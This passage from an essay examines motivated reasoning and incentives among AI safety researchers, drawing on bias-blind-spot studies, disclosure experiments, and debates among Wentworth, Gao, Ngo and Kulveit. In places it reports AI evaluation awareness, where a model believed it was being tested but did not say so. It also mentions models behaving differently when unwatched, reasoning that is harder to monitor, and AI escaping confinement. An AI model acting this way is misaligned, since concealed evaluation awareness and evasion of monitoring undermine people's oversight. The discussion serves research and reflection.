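*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to do this translation. One copy of a model describes a piece of internal activity in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed people were evaluating it but didn't say so.

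The announcements fit two readings. On one, both teams honestly changed their minds after they spent years on a goal, learned that it was harder than they had hoped, and found more urgent work that suited their skills. On the other, they moved the goal to where they could make progress. Pursuing full understanding gave them little to show their employers, while the value of tools that a company can use within 18 months is very easy to see. The explanation "This is difficult and that is going well" doesn't settle the question, because a team that had moved its goal for this reason would say roughly the same thing.

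One test is whether the teams lowered their claims along with their goals. If Karl stops trying to find out whether a chatbot is safe and starts measuring how polite it is, he may have a good reason. He has deceived himself or somebody else only if he still says he is finding out whether it is safe. Both teams have lowered their claims, and neither offers the easier work as a substitute for the certainty that the old goal promised. Asked whether it is just giving up, Google DeepMind's team answers "Maybe?" and says that it has, strictly speaking, given up on complete reverse-engineering. Nanda says that interpretability won't solve safety by itself. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's new monitoring tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

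Google DeepMind's team also considers whether it changed course to prove itself useful to Google. It says it didn't, because it has a lot of autonomy and people outside AI companies have argued for much the same approach. The denial is weak evidence, since Karl would deny it too. The outsiders' agreement is better evidence, but the team also thanks them for influencing its views, so they didn't all reach the conclusion independently.

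The change may do harm even if both teams are sincere. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that a method can improve a safety score without teaching anyone how a model works, and that a real discovery about a model may not improve any score. If a team judges projects only by scores, it will keep the ones that beat simpler methods, whether or not anyone learned anything from them. The essay's example is the translation method, because the first copy of the model can describe things that the internal activity doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main cases with other methods, which reduces this worry for those cases but not for every description the method produces.

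Some researchers think the ambitious goal is still worth pursuing. Gao argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that reports of its failure are exaggerated and that researchers keep finding simpler and more accurate accounts of how parts of networks work. One well-known obstacle was that single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In an early image model, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata reports that after some ordinary design improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He calls this a working hypothesis, and he works for Goodfire, an interpretability start-up that would benefit if he were right.

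Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's own fellowship programme, found that single neurons in language models usually detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The study came out ten days before Lindsey's announcement. Its findings don't conflict with the announcement, because a few interpretable neurons are a long way from a full explanation of a model. But if such results accumulate and the ambitious goal starts to look feasible, a team that left it because it was too difficult should become more interested in it again, while a team that mainly wanted something to show its managers would have less reason to go back.

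Wentworth's opinion of interpretability complicates the charge of streetlighting. He thinks most interpretability work is poor, but he has said the field would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the world had about ten times as much time as it seems to have. The two teams therefore moved away from one of the few kinds of work that a severe critic respects, though they had a good reason to leave if he is right about how little time there is.

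### Bulverism

In an essay from the 1940s, C. S. Lewis invented a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father only says so because he is a man. Ezekiel realises that he need never refute anyone again, because he can assume that his opponent is wrong and then explain how the opponent came to be so silly. Lewis called this "Bulverism". It is a form of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by where it came from.

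Lewis also imagined a man who goes through his accounts and concludes that he has plenty of money in the bank. A friend who suspects wishful thinking has to do the sum herself, because she can't learn whether it is right by studying his state of mind. His wishes matter only if the sum is wrong, since they may then help explain the mistake.

Wentworth's essay contains very little argument against the research itself, because he leaves that to other posts. One reviewer called this kind of post "armchair psychologizing" about opponents' "cognitive deficits" and complained that most of it read like someone who prefers physics-style research objecting to other people's taste. Another found the account of flinching away insightful, but thought that people with good judgement can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without confronting the whole problem. If the arguments Wentworth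 links to succeed, he has followed Lewis's advice to show that people are wrong before explaining why they went wrong. But a reader who skips those arguments will read an explanation of a mistake without having been shown that it is one.

A commenter also objected to Wentworth's claim that a researcher who loses one rationalisation will soon find another, saying it would be surprising if people managed to flinch away from valid arguments against every kind of useless work. Benson-Tilsen replied that a single warped belief can hide many flaws. His example is someone attached to the idea of keeping a dangerous AI locked up. When critics show how a very capable AI could escape, they decide that no AI will ever be that capable. That belief also keeps them from seeing what is wrong with a different plan, in which a company releases its AI in stages and recalls it if it misbehaves.

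Wentworth said that in his experience, by contrast, researchers usually accept the problem he describes but maintain that their work is valuable anyway, perhaps as part of a larger solution. He thinks contributing in this way is much harder than they realise, since nobody knows what the rest of the solution looks like. Benson-Tilsen said Wentworth's account matched about half of the cases he had seen.

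Benson-Tilsen's account predicts that people who lose an argument will deny some fact about AI and repeat that denial when they discuss unrelated plans. Wentworth's predicts that they will accept the fact but describe the value of their work differently. Someone could test these predictions by recording a few dozen such arguments and counting how often each reaction occurs. But if defenders of the diagnosis accept either reaction as proof of flinching, and a calm rebuttal as well, the diagnosis no longer rules out any reaction.

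There is also some evidence against the diagnosis. Another commenter had seen researchers respond well when a critic read their papers and talked through the details. They were willing to discuss how their work might fail, and some changed direction. He thought critics such as Wentworth and Benson-Tilsen mostly repeat one general objection, often apparently without having read the paper. He made a partial exception for Wentworth's critique of "AI control", which tries to keep people safe even from AI systems that aren't aligned. Wentworth replied that he expected the critique to lead almost nobody to do useful research. He again attributed his opponents' views to a defect in their thinking, saying that people who like the control agenda seem to match phrases without any model of the world behind them.

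Gao's main objection to the essay was that most work in any field is poor, often predictably so, and partly because of bad incentives. He estimated that at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, are useless for building AGI, yet AI has advanced alarmingly fast. So bad alignment research, and incentives to produce it, can't show that there is no good research. Wentworth accepted this but said his complaint was that the alignment work that attracts the most attention and followers is worthless.

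Gao answered that the same had been true of AI in general. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and almost nobody noticed OpenAI's paper on scaling laws when it came out. He then listed four kinds of alignment research that he thought might be good, including debate and deliberately creating misaligned models to study them. Wentworth called all four basically useless for aligning systems much smarter than people, at least as currently practised. He made an exception for one mathematical approach to how networks learn. By this point they were arguing about the research itself, not about either man's psychology.

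Another critic of the essay was an organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had cited as an example of research going in the right direction. The organiser said he was flattered, shared some of the concerns, and thought theory was neglected. But he found the blanket dismissals silly and feared that they would antagonise people and make theory harder to promote. His criticism is more believable than that of the researchers Wentworth attacks, because he objected to an argument he gains from.

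### What the critics stand to gain

Critics of adjacent work have motives too. A theorist known for seeing a difficulty that others miss would lose standing if it turned out to be minor. Someone who has spent years campaigning for a pause in AI development would find good news about alignment awkward, because it weakens the case she has made to her friends and donors. An independent researcher who turned down a job at an AI company may need to believe the job was worthless.

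Wentworth sets the standard for the hard parts at roughly the level of a physics postdoc. He says he has only an undergraduate degree, but that someone compared the list of things he studied to a home-made doctorate. He may be right about the standard, but he meets it and most of the people he criticises don't.

Theorists get even less feedback than Karl. His tests can at least come out badly, but people can hold a theory about minds that don't exist yet for decades without finding a fact that contradicts it. One researcher who disagrees with much of the mainstream warned himself and others like him against settling into the role of the outsider who talks about interesting ideas and makes no real progress. Benson-Tilsen also advises people working on the hard parts to notice when they secretly hope an idea is good because it would bring them recognition or funding.

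These incentives differ in size. Few theorists own millions of dollars in shares whose value depends on alignment being hard. But status and identity can matter a great deal to someone who earns little, and nobody has measured which side's incentives distort beliefs more. After both sides have pointed out each other's motives, they still have to estimate the value of the work itself.

### When motive should lower trust

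Lewis's friend can ignore the man's wishes because she can see his accounts. If she had only his word that he was rich, it would matter a lot whether he was trying to impress her.

Suppose Karl tells a funder that the chatbot gave harmful medical advice in 40 of 1,000 conversations. She can ask for the transcripts and have someone else read them. His motives still matter a little, because he chose which results to show her, but they can't change what the chatbot wrote. If he tells her that in his judgement the tests will still matter for systems far more capable than people, she has nothing to check. She has to rely on his judgement, so she should care whether anything other than the evidence has influenced it.

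Even then, a motive is no reason for her to believe the opposite of what he says. If he would have praised the tests whether or not they were any good, she learns nothing from his praise and should go back to what she thought before he spoke. Endorsements from people with a milder bias are still some evidence, though weaker than they appear.

Some of Anthropic's reasons for changing course are easier to check than others. Lindsey's claim that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without writing out its reasoning comes from tests that Anthropic has published, and OpenAI, a competitor, has found that its own model's reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, so a reader can accept the claim without trusting Lindsey's motives. His team's judgement that full understanding can wait is much harder to check, and the team works for a company that can use the new tools right away. A reader who can't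 assess the technical arguments should give that judgement less weight than if it came from someone with nothing to gain. She should also listen to Gao and Cammarata, who disagree with it, while remembering that they have put a lot of work into pursuing full understanding and would like that work to succeed.

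## How to check one's own case

If Karl asked himself whether his job had shaped his opinion of his tests, he would find no sign that it had and honestly answer no. Priya would do the same, but only she would be right. So neither of them can tell by introspection whether their job has influenced them.

### Seeing bias in other people

In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross described eight common biases to 24 Stanford students, such as taking credit for successes and blaming circumstances for failures. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. Students in another class rated themselves less biased than their classmates. They did not rate themselves better on procrastination or fear of public speaking, which are hard to miss in oneself.

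Learning about a bias doesn't seem to help much. In another experiment, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 of them (87%) rated themselves better than average overall. They then read that 70–80% of people overrate themselves in this way, and said how an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 said they had rated themselves too highly. The others said their ratings had been accurate or too modest. Some of them were surely right, but 87% of students can't all be better than the typical student. Karl could likewise read a book on motivated reasoning and recognize it mainly in his colleagues.

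Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated these studies with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States and again found a large gap between how people rate themselves and others. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, also found the gap but suspect that the question partly creates it. Participants first read that people in general show some bias, which more or less tells them how to rate the average person but not how to rate themselves.

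People's opinions of their own objectivity are poor evidence of it. Mandel and colleagues gave 404 people tasks that measured six biases. The people who claimed the biggest advantage over others on a given bias were actually less prone to it for only one of the six. Pronin (2007) suggests in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* that people misjudge their own bias because they rely largely on introspection, while bias tends to work unconsciously.

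### Whether intelligence protects anyone

Many people in AI safety are unusually good at mathematics, and some of them believe that cleverness makes self-deception worse. This belief is more popular than the evidence justifies.

West, Meserve and Stanovich reported in 2012 that people who scored higher on measures of thinking ability had a larger blind spot. Mandel and colleagues found the same, with a correlation of 0.20, so ability accounted for only about 4% of the variation. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a LessWrong post, criticizes the magazine for presenting the 2012 finding as a claim that smart people are more biased, although West and his co-authors had noted that most biases are smaller in more able people. In Mandel and colleagues' tasks, abler people were less prone to three of the six biases, but there was no sign that they were less prone to the self-serving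 bias, the one closest to Karl's problem.

The other evidence that people often cite comes from a puzzle about gun control. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example with made-up figures:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without it | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control (223 out of 298) and in 84% of the cities without it (107 out of 128), so the figures are evidence for gun control. Someone in a hurry sees that 223 is the biggest number and concludes that gun control increases crime.

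In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave puzzles of this kind to 1,111 American adults. Some saw the figures as results for a ban on concealed handguns, others as results for a skin cream, and the researchers swapped the column headings for half of each group so that the correct answer changed. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream version whatever their politics, but on the handgun version they did much better only when the correct answer suited their side. People were more likely to get the handgun version right when the answer suited their side, by 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 points among the highly numerate.

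Later studies have mostly failed to find this pattern. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one independent team that reproduced it, six that didn't and three with mixed results. Kahan and Peters blamed small and unrepresentative samples. A guest post on Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project site (2017) also questioned whether one of the failures was a convincing replication. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, after one of the original researchers agreed it would meet the objection about samples. They kept the original numbers and used five political topics.

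People were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. This gap was practically the same at every level of numeracy, and numerate people were more accurate whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control, the bias was, if anything, concentrated among the less numerate. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* had less clear results. Numerate participants judged two opposing studies more evenly overall, but the researchers couldn't tell whether numeracy reduced the influence of people's own attitudes.

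So Karl's ability probably hasn't made him worse, and it does help him read a table, but it gives him no reason to think he is exempt. The experiments were also short and mostly about politics.

### Hamming's question and Critch's estimate

Better checks give Karl an answer he can compare with something other than his own feeling of sincerity. The best-known one comes from Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs. In a 1986 talk, *You and Your Research*, he recalled joining the chemists at lunch and asking them what the important problems in their field were. Later he asked which important problems they were working on, and eventually he asked why they were doing their work if it wasn't important and wouldn't lead to anything important. After that he had to find somebody else to eat with. Months later, one chemist told him that he had thought about the question all summer and that, although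 he hadn't changed his research, he thought the exercise had been well worth it.

Karl should list the most important problems in AI safety before he thinks about his tests. The chemists likewise named the important problems before they had any reason to include their own, and some participants in the lawsuit experiment similarly read the file before they learned which side they were on. If the tests aren't on Karl's list, he may still have a good reason to run them, but he has to say what it is.

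Hamming counted a problem as important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it. He left out time travel, which would have huge consequences, because nobody knows how to begin. By this rule, Carol could dismiss her hard problem as unimportant a few seconds after she first saw it clearly. It would be safer for her to list the problems that would matter most if solved, separately list the ones she can see how to start on, and look at those that appear only on the first list.

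The next check is to make a rough numerical estimate, as Critch wanted and his climate scientists had at least attempted. "This might help" is compatible with any outcome. If Karl writes that there is a 10% chance his tests will change how the company trains its next model, he can find out in a year whether they did, and after several guesses like this he will have some idea of how much to trust his own judgment.

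Karl can also imagine that the job came with no pay, no title and no colleagues he liked, and ask whether he would still say that the tests address the hard parts. If he suspects he would say only that they were probably useful for something, then his belief rests partly on pay, title and colleagues when it should rest on evidence. Asking whether he would still do the work is a bad test. Ruth would quit at once because she has rent to pay, and there is nothing wrong with her beliefs.

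Incentives can also push in both directions. An economist who moved from development work to AI policy said the move meant giving up experience in poor countries, part of an identity, and a job that sounded admirable at parties. A commenter replied that social pressure among effective altruists strongly favored AI and similar causes. The economist agreed, and thought it was probably no coincidence that the final decision had come at an effective altruism retreat.

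### Galef's five tests

Julia Galef collects several more thought experiments in *The Scout Mindset* (2021). In the double standard test, Karl asks whether he would accept his own argument if someone else made it. If an employee of a rival company said that its moral testing addressed the hard parts, would he agree or be skeptical?

The outsider test involves imagining what a newcomer would do in one's place. Galef's example is Intel, which in 1985 was losing money on memory chips, the product that had made it known. Andy Grove asked his fellow executive Gordon Moore what a new chief executive would do if the board fired them both. Moore said a new chief would stop making memory chips, and they decided to do that themselves. A stranger with Karl's skills and contacts, but without his two years of effort, might well pick a different project.

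For the conformity test, Karl imagines that his colleagues have all changed their minds and now think the tests matter little. If his confidence would fall too, he has been deferring to them. Deferring may be reasonable, but then he shouldn't count his opinion as independent evidence. For the status quo test, he imagines that he works somewhere else and has just been offered his present job, and asks whether he would take it.

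Galef caught her own bias with the last of the five, the selective sceptic test. While writing the book, she came across a study that went against her argument and quickly found flaws in its method. She then asked what she would have done if the study had supported her, and realised she would have put it in the book. She went back to the studies she had planned to cite and found that some had similar flaws.

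These tests all rely on imagination, and someone who badly wants a particular answer can imagine whatever supports it. Galef is clear that they don't reveal what is true. They are more reliable when a person can actually carry them out. For example, Karl could ask a colleague for the methods section of a new paper without its results, and grade the method before he knows whom the paper helps.

### Builder and breaker

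The Alignment Research Center uses a two-role game in its work on eliciting latent knowledge. A builder proposes a way to train a safe AI system, and a breaker describes a situation where the proposal would fail. The builder then repairs the proposal or starts again. One person can play both roles.

Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, recommends that people who are new to the hard parts of alignment play the game of breaking alignment proposals five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. He suggests they start by breaking five proposals, then invent one or two and break those, along with some from the literature. When a proposal fails, he wants them to draw a bold general lesson, such as "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X", and then try to refute that lesson too.

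He advises beginners to use full plans for a safe and useful AGI instead of components, because otherwise they won't learn about "shell games", in which each part of a plan leaves the difficulty to another part. Suppose a plan relies on one AI system to check another. The breaker asks why anyone should trust the checker, and the builder answers that interpretability tools will reveal whether it is honest. The breaker then asks whether the tools will work on a system that capable, and the builder answers that AI systems will help to develop them. Each component looks sound to the person working on it, but nobody is working on how to establish that the AI systems can be trusted.

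Karl can use the game to find out where his tests belong. He writes down a complete plan that includes them, breaks it, then crosses out the tests and breaks it again. If the plan fails at the same place and for the same reason both times, the tests don't address that problem. They may still help with another part of the plan. He may also go easy on his own plan, so it would be better if the breaker were somebody who would enjoy winning.

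### A job offer, worked through

Nora, an invented researcher, has an offer from an AI company. She would test whether its chatbot refuses dangerous requests, and look for holes, meaning ways of wording a request that get the chatbot to explain, say, how to make a dangerous pathogen. She likes the team and the salary is excellent. Before she replies, she writes down how two years in the post could do some good:

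1. She finds a dangerous hole that the company's present tests miss (0.8).
2. The company closes it before release (0.7).
3. The repair holds against people who try to get round it (0.5).
4. Nobody else would have found the hole in time (0.4).

The product is about 0.11. Nora then does the same calculation for two alternatives. One is a similar post at a government institute that tests several companies' models. She would have less access there and companies could ignore her, so she estimates 0.06. The other is a grant to study whether a model that refuses in tests will also refuse when its input strongly indicates that nobody is watching, which she considers close to the hard parts. She gives herself only a 0.005 chance of a result that matters, but thinks success would be worth ten closed holes, so the product is 0.05.

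The company's offer is slightly ahead. If each of her four numbers is 0.1 too high, the product falls to 0.05 and the offer loses its lead. So she looks for facts that could replace her guesses, and calls the man who held the post before her. She asks him for counts rather than his opinion of the work's value, because he has his own reasons to say it was valuable.

In the first version of the story, he reported ten dangerous holes in two years. The company closed seven before release, and outside testers independently found six of the ten at about the same time. This supports her figures for steps 2 and 4. Even if her other two figures are each 0.1 too high, the product of all four is still 0.08, so the job still passes the check.

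She also writes down what would show that she was wrong. If after six months she has found nothing that the old tests missed, or if the company knowingly releases a model with a dangerous flaw she has reported, she will start applying elsewhere. On a separate line, she writes that the work has a one in a hundred chance of helping anyone control systems far more capable than people. She can take the job knowing this, as Ruth took hers. Unlike Karl, who has no such note from his first week, she can look back at her estimate. If two years later she puts the chance at one in three, she should be able to name the finding that changed her mind.

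In the second version, the company closed only two of the ten holes before release, and outside testers found nine of the ten anyway. Step 2 drops to 0.2 and step 4 to 0.1, and the product is 0.008. The government post now looks more than seven times as good as the company job, and the grant about six times as good. Nora may still take the company's offer because she wants the money, and that is honest if she says so. But if she decides that evening that the job's real value is her influence on colleagues, she may be right. She should then give influence a number, add it to the other two options wherever it applies, and ask herself why she hadn't thought of it before the telephone call.

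In the first version of Nora's arithmetic, the grant would come out ahead of the job if she thought its success was worth more than about 22 closed holes. Someone who shares Soares's view would probably say thousands. The arithmetic can't settle how hard alignment is, but it does let Nora see that her decision depends largely on her view of that.

### Signs other people can see

Friends and colleagues can't observe Nora's motives, but they can watch what she does. All of the signs below have innocent explanations.

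| What they might notice | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Her reasons change while her conclusion stays the same. | She may have had several good reasons, or found a better one. |
| She can't name a result that would make her stop. | Perhaps nobody had asked her before, and some research takes years to produce any result. |
| She came round to her employer's view soon after joining. | She may have seen unpublished evidence. |
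| She picks hostile papers apart and skims friendly ones. | The hostile papers may be worse, and a surprising claim deserves more checking. |
| She gets irritable when people ask how the project helps. | It may be the fifth time that week, and they may have asked rudely. |
| She tells funders one thing and friends another. | This suggests a liar like Tom. Karl tells everyone the same thing. |

The first sign is more informative if a colleague also asks her how confident she is in the project now. Someone who had three reasons for a project and lost one should be somewhat less confident in it, even if the other two are good. If her confidence stays the same whichever reasons she gives up, it probably didn't depend on them.

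People who watch for these signs are biased too. Pronin and colleagues gave 20 pairs of students a supposed test of social intelligence, then randomly told one student in each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the pairs, the student with the high score thought the test more valid. The high scorers believed that the score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test (5.00 on a 7-point scale) much more than their own (3.67). The low scorers thought it had influenced both about equally. Someone who has done well at an AI company may therefore be more likely to attribute a rejected applicant's criticism to resentment than to suspect that success has affected her own opinion of the company.

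## What reduces the distortion

Nobody has tested a remedy for motivated reasoning on AI safety researchers, but psychologists and economists have tested several on students, online workers, and people who say they work in finance or law. Some failed, including warning people about the bias. Babcock and colleagues report that when they warned participants in the motorcycle lawsuit, the two sides' guesses about the judge's decision stayed just as far apart and they settled no more often. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

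### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

In *Creating Convergence*, the same researchers had 49 pairs of business students argue the lawsuit for points toward their course grades. In 23 of the pairs, the students first read that litigants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, then wrote down the weaknesses in theirs.

| | No list (26 pairs) | List (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
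| Gap between the two sides' guesses about the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |

The pairs who made lists also paid about half as much in legal fees. These are large effects, but the sample was small. Nine pairs without lists failed to settle, compared with one pair with lists. The instructions also told each side in which direction its guess was likely to be wrong, so some students may simply have adjusted their guesses to match. A later replication found a weaker bias in this lawsuit, so there may be less bias for the lists to correct than there seemed to be in 1997.

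Neither the students' opponents nor the judge ever saw the lists. Karl could be similarly frank about his tests in a private note. But if a funder's application form asked for his project's weaknesses, he would have good reason to pick ones that sound like strengths.

A similar remedy is to imagine that the evidence had come out the other way. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tried this in *Considering the opposite*, with people weighing new evidence on a social issue and people testing a hunch about someone's personality. Imagining the opposite result reduced bias in both cases and worked better than asking people to be as fair as possible. Whenever Karl reads a paper, he could ask whether he would think as well of the method if the results had gone against him. Julia Galef asked herself much the same question about the study she nearly dismissed.

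There is some evidence that this kind of exercise helps experts too. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that a suggested number had less effect on experts' estimates if the experts first listed arguments against it. But these experts had no stake in the answer, so the result is only weak evidence about people who do.

### Judging before learning what pays

People tend to judge evidence more fairly when they learn their incentive only after judging it. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, asked whether people would choose this order. More than 9,000 people acted as advisers, each recommending one of two products to a client. Product A gave the client a 60% chance of $2. Product B gave either an 80% or a 40% chance of $2, with both equally likely. The adviser saw the result of one random draw from B and earned 15 cents for recommending whichever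 product carried the commission.

Suppose the draw from B paid nothing. The chance that B is the bad version rises from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%.

B is then worth $1.00 to the client on average, while A is worth $1.20. An adviser with a commission on B can therefore earn 15 cents by recommending it, which costs the client 20 cents on average.

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers chose whether advisers learned of their commission or saw the draw first. When the commission conflicted with the client's interest, 79% of advisers recommended the product that paid them if they had learned of the commission first. Seeing the draw first reduced this to 62%, which was still a majority.

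In the main experiment, advisers could choose whether to see the draw or the commission first, and they split roughly evenly when the choice was free. When seeing the draw first cost 5 cents, a third of the commission, 30% of advisers paid for it. When the same charge applied to seeing the commission first, 41% paid. Advisers who behaved more selfishly in a separate task were more likely to want to see the commission first.

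The researchers showed most advisers the information in the order they wanted, and a random minority in the other order. Among advisers who wanted to see the draw first, those who had to see the commission first recommended the paying product about 9 percentage points more often than those who got their wish. Among advisers who wanted to see the commission first, those who had to see the draw first recommended it about 10 points less often than those who got their wish. Seeing the draw first therefore also improved the advice of people who would have chosen not to. If such a remedy is voluntary, many of the people who need it most won't use it.

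Some of the advisers may have known which product was better, which would make them more like Tom than Karl. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia did find that, among advisers who got the order they chose, those who saw the commission first changed their beliefs less after an unwelcome draw than those who saw the draw first. But the researchers call the evidence that advisers actively suppressed bad news suggestive and weak.

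### Telling people about a conflict of interest

Disclosing a financial interest can make the distortion worse. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this than when they didn't, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough.

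Later studies found that the effect of disclosure depends on the setting. Sunita Sah and colleagues found that when an adviser discloses a conflict of interest, people sometimes feel pressure to follow advice they distrust, because refusing would look like an accusation. They feel less pressure when they can decide in private. Sah and Loewenstein also found that requiring disclosure leads many advisers to turn down conflicts of interest when they can.

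A researcher at an AI company should disclose that she owns its shares, because listeners can't allow for a financial interest they don't know about. But disclosure doesn't make her opinion more accurate, and it may make her feel freer to exaggerate. It would help more if she learned about the disclosure rule before she accepted the shares.

### Before and after taking a job

The experiments on order suggest that a newcomer should rank the problems in AI safety before she looks at vacancies. Once she knows that a well-paid team in a pleasant city works on a problem, she will find it harder to rank that problem low. To learn enough to rank the problems, she might spend a few weeks reading people who disagree with one another.

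If she takes a job, she can write down her cruxes and a date for reviewing them, as Nora in effect did with her six-month test. The review should come well before or after any bonus or release of shares. She could also give a copy to a friend outside the company, because an inconvenient note is easy to forget if no one else has it.

A researcher will find it easier to face evidence that her work doesn't matter if she can afford to quit. Suppose two colleagues each take home $200,000 a year. After two years, the one who spends $60,000 a year has saved enough to live on for more than four and a half years, while the one who spends $150,000 has saved enough for eight months. If both begin to suspect that their work is useless, the second has much more to fear from looking into it. No experiment has tested whether savings protect researchers' judgement, but they do make it easier to leave.

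Imagining a way out can also help. In *Leave a Line of Retreat* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky borrows Sun Tzu's advice to leave a surrounded enemy an escape route. He suggests that someone who dreads a conclusion first imagine in detail what they would do if it were true, and only then ask whether it is. Karl might picture telling his manager that the tests don't address the hard parts, and realise that she would probably just ask him to carry on. He could then do the same job as Ruth for the same salary, while judging its value more accurately.

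Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, uses the same phrase when he advises people to keep lines of retreat open. He warns against committing to sacrifice more than necessary, because people who grit their teeth for a good cause often give up things they could have kept. He also tells readers that they may not be suited to research on the hard parts, and that this is fine. This advice is practical as well as kind, because if a community treats declining such research as a moral failure, people who decline it have a strong motive to believe that whatever they do instead is just as important.

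### An unrelated job, or a long grant

Benson-Tilsen has also suggested taking a job unrelated to AI safety and spending about five hours a week on original research. He admits he doesn't know whether this has worked for anyone.

An accountant's salary and standing at her firm don't depend on whether she thinks interpretability addresses the hard parts of alignment. No funder can cut her off for lack of results either, so with such a job Alice could have stayed with her hard problem for as long as she liked. But five hours of research a week for 48 weeks is only 240 hours a year, so the accountant would need about eight years to match the 1,900 or so hours that a full-time researcher works in one. That is a problem for Benson-Tilsen, who already thinks that ordinary science is too slow to solve alignment. She would also have few research colleagues to catch her mistakes.

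A more expensive proposal is to fund newcomers for one to four years of open investigation, without requiring any particular output. This would address selection directly. In the invented example of a hundred newcomers, funders decided every year whom to keep, and after three years 95% of those left worked on the easy problem. Suppose the funders instead gave everyone three years of funding and then applied the same renewal chances once. They would keep 15 people on the hard problem and 40 on the easy one, so 73% would work on the easy problem. This would cost 300 person-years of funding over the three years, compared with about 190 under annual renewal.

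The same money would therefore support about a third fewer newcomers. Some would waste the time, and a funder couldn't easily tell which ones. Carol could also spend four comfortable years avoiding the hard problem. But newcomers are probably much cheaper to influence than the established scientists Myers studied.

A commenter under *What just happened?* described a milder version of the problem. The commenter thought many of the junior researchers who took up AI control, the agenda Wentworth criticised, had "kinda wasted their time" because they didn't understand why its leading researchers had chosen it. On small grants and in training programmes, they were building things by their third day. The commenter would rather they had spent six weeks reading and two weeks writing proposals, and suspected that mentors would have welcomed this if anyone had asked.

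### Ngo's standards

In *What just happened?*, Ngo proposes standards for the whole community as well as for individuals. He compares arguments about one person's marginal impact to a plan to invest in a stock market bubble and sell just before it bursts. The plan could work in principle, but everyone else is making the same plan, and each investor makes the bubble bigger. He therefore asks people to act as if they were choosing for many others as well as themselves. Suppose ten engineers could each justify taking a harmful job by saying that one of the other nine would take it anyway. Under Ngo's standard, each would have to ask whether all ten should refuse it.

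Ngo also wants people to state the cruxes behind their big decisions in public, admit when a crux turns out to be false, and say if they have replaced it with another. He prefers individual statements because group ones make it hard to hold anyone responsible. For example, he argues that if Amodei had said publicly that he intended Anthropic not to advance capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded properly when it began to do so.

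This standard might have helped Ngo himself with the offer from Resolution. If he had first published what he would need to hear before accepting, he would have found it harder to say yes without asking.

Ngo also asks influential people for honest retrospectives. He gives Christiano some credit for writing one about RLHF, but says almost none of the field's other leading figures have done the same. A retrospective can be self-serving, but once it is public, people who remember events differently can correct it, as several did with Ngo's.

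Ngo's last standard is that people should have enough integrity to sometimes move away from money, prestige or power. One of his examples is MIRI, which kept its research private by default for fear of speeding up AI. Another is a writer known as Janus, who knew more than a year before most people that language models do better when they write out their reasoning step by step. As Ngo understands it, Janus didn't publicise this widely because of the same fear. Ngo doesn't consider generosity good evidence of integrity, and points to Sam Bankman-Fried, a donor who was convicted of fraud. He is more impressed by people who criticise the powerful when few others will.

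### Kulveit's objection

Jan Kulveit belongs to the Prague group that kept its ideas about AI agents to itself and got almost no credit for doing so. He thinks Ngo underestimates how hard it is to live by such standards.

One of Ngo's examples of integrity is Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI, left, and then warned the public about the company and AI. Kulveit points out that people listened partly because Kokotajlo had worked there. If Kokotajlo had had even better foresight, he would never have joined, and hardly anyone would have heard of him. Kulveit adds that the same is partly true of Ngo, whose years at DeepMind and OpenAI brought him readers and the money to work on whatever interests him. People now famous for their integrity therefore tend to have made a choice earlier that the standards would discourage.

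Kulveit's deeper objection is that people want status, money, power and sex, and have no clean boundary between what they want and what they believe. If a community repeatedly asks them to give these things up, most won't knowingly choose money over everyone's survival. Instead, their beliefs will shift, through what he calls the "epistemic distortion field", until the well-paid job looks harmless or even helpful. This also damages the community's knowledge.

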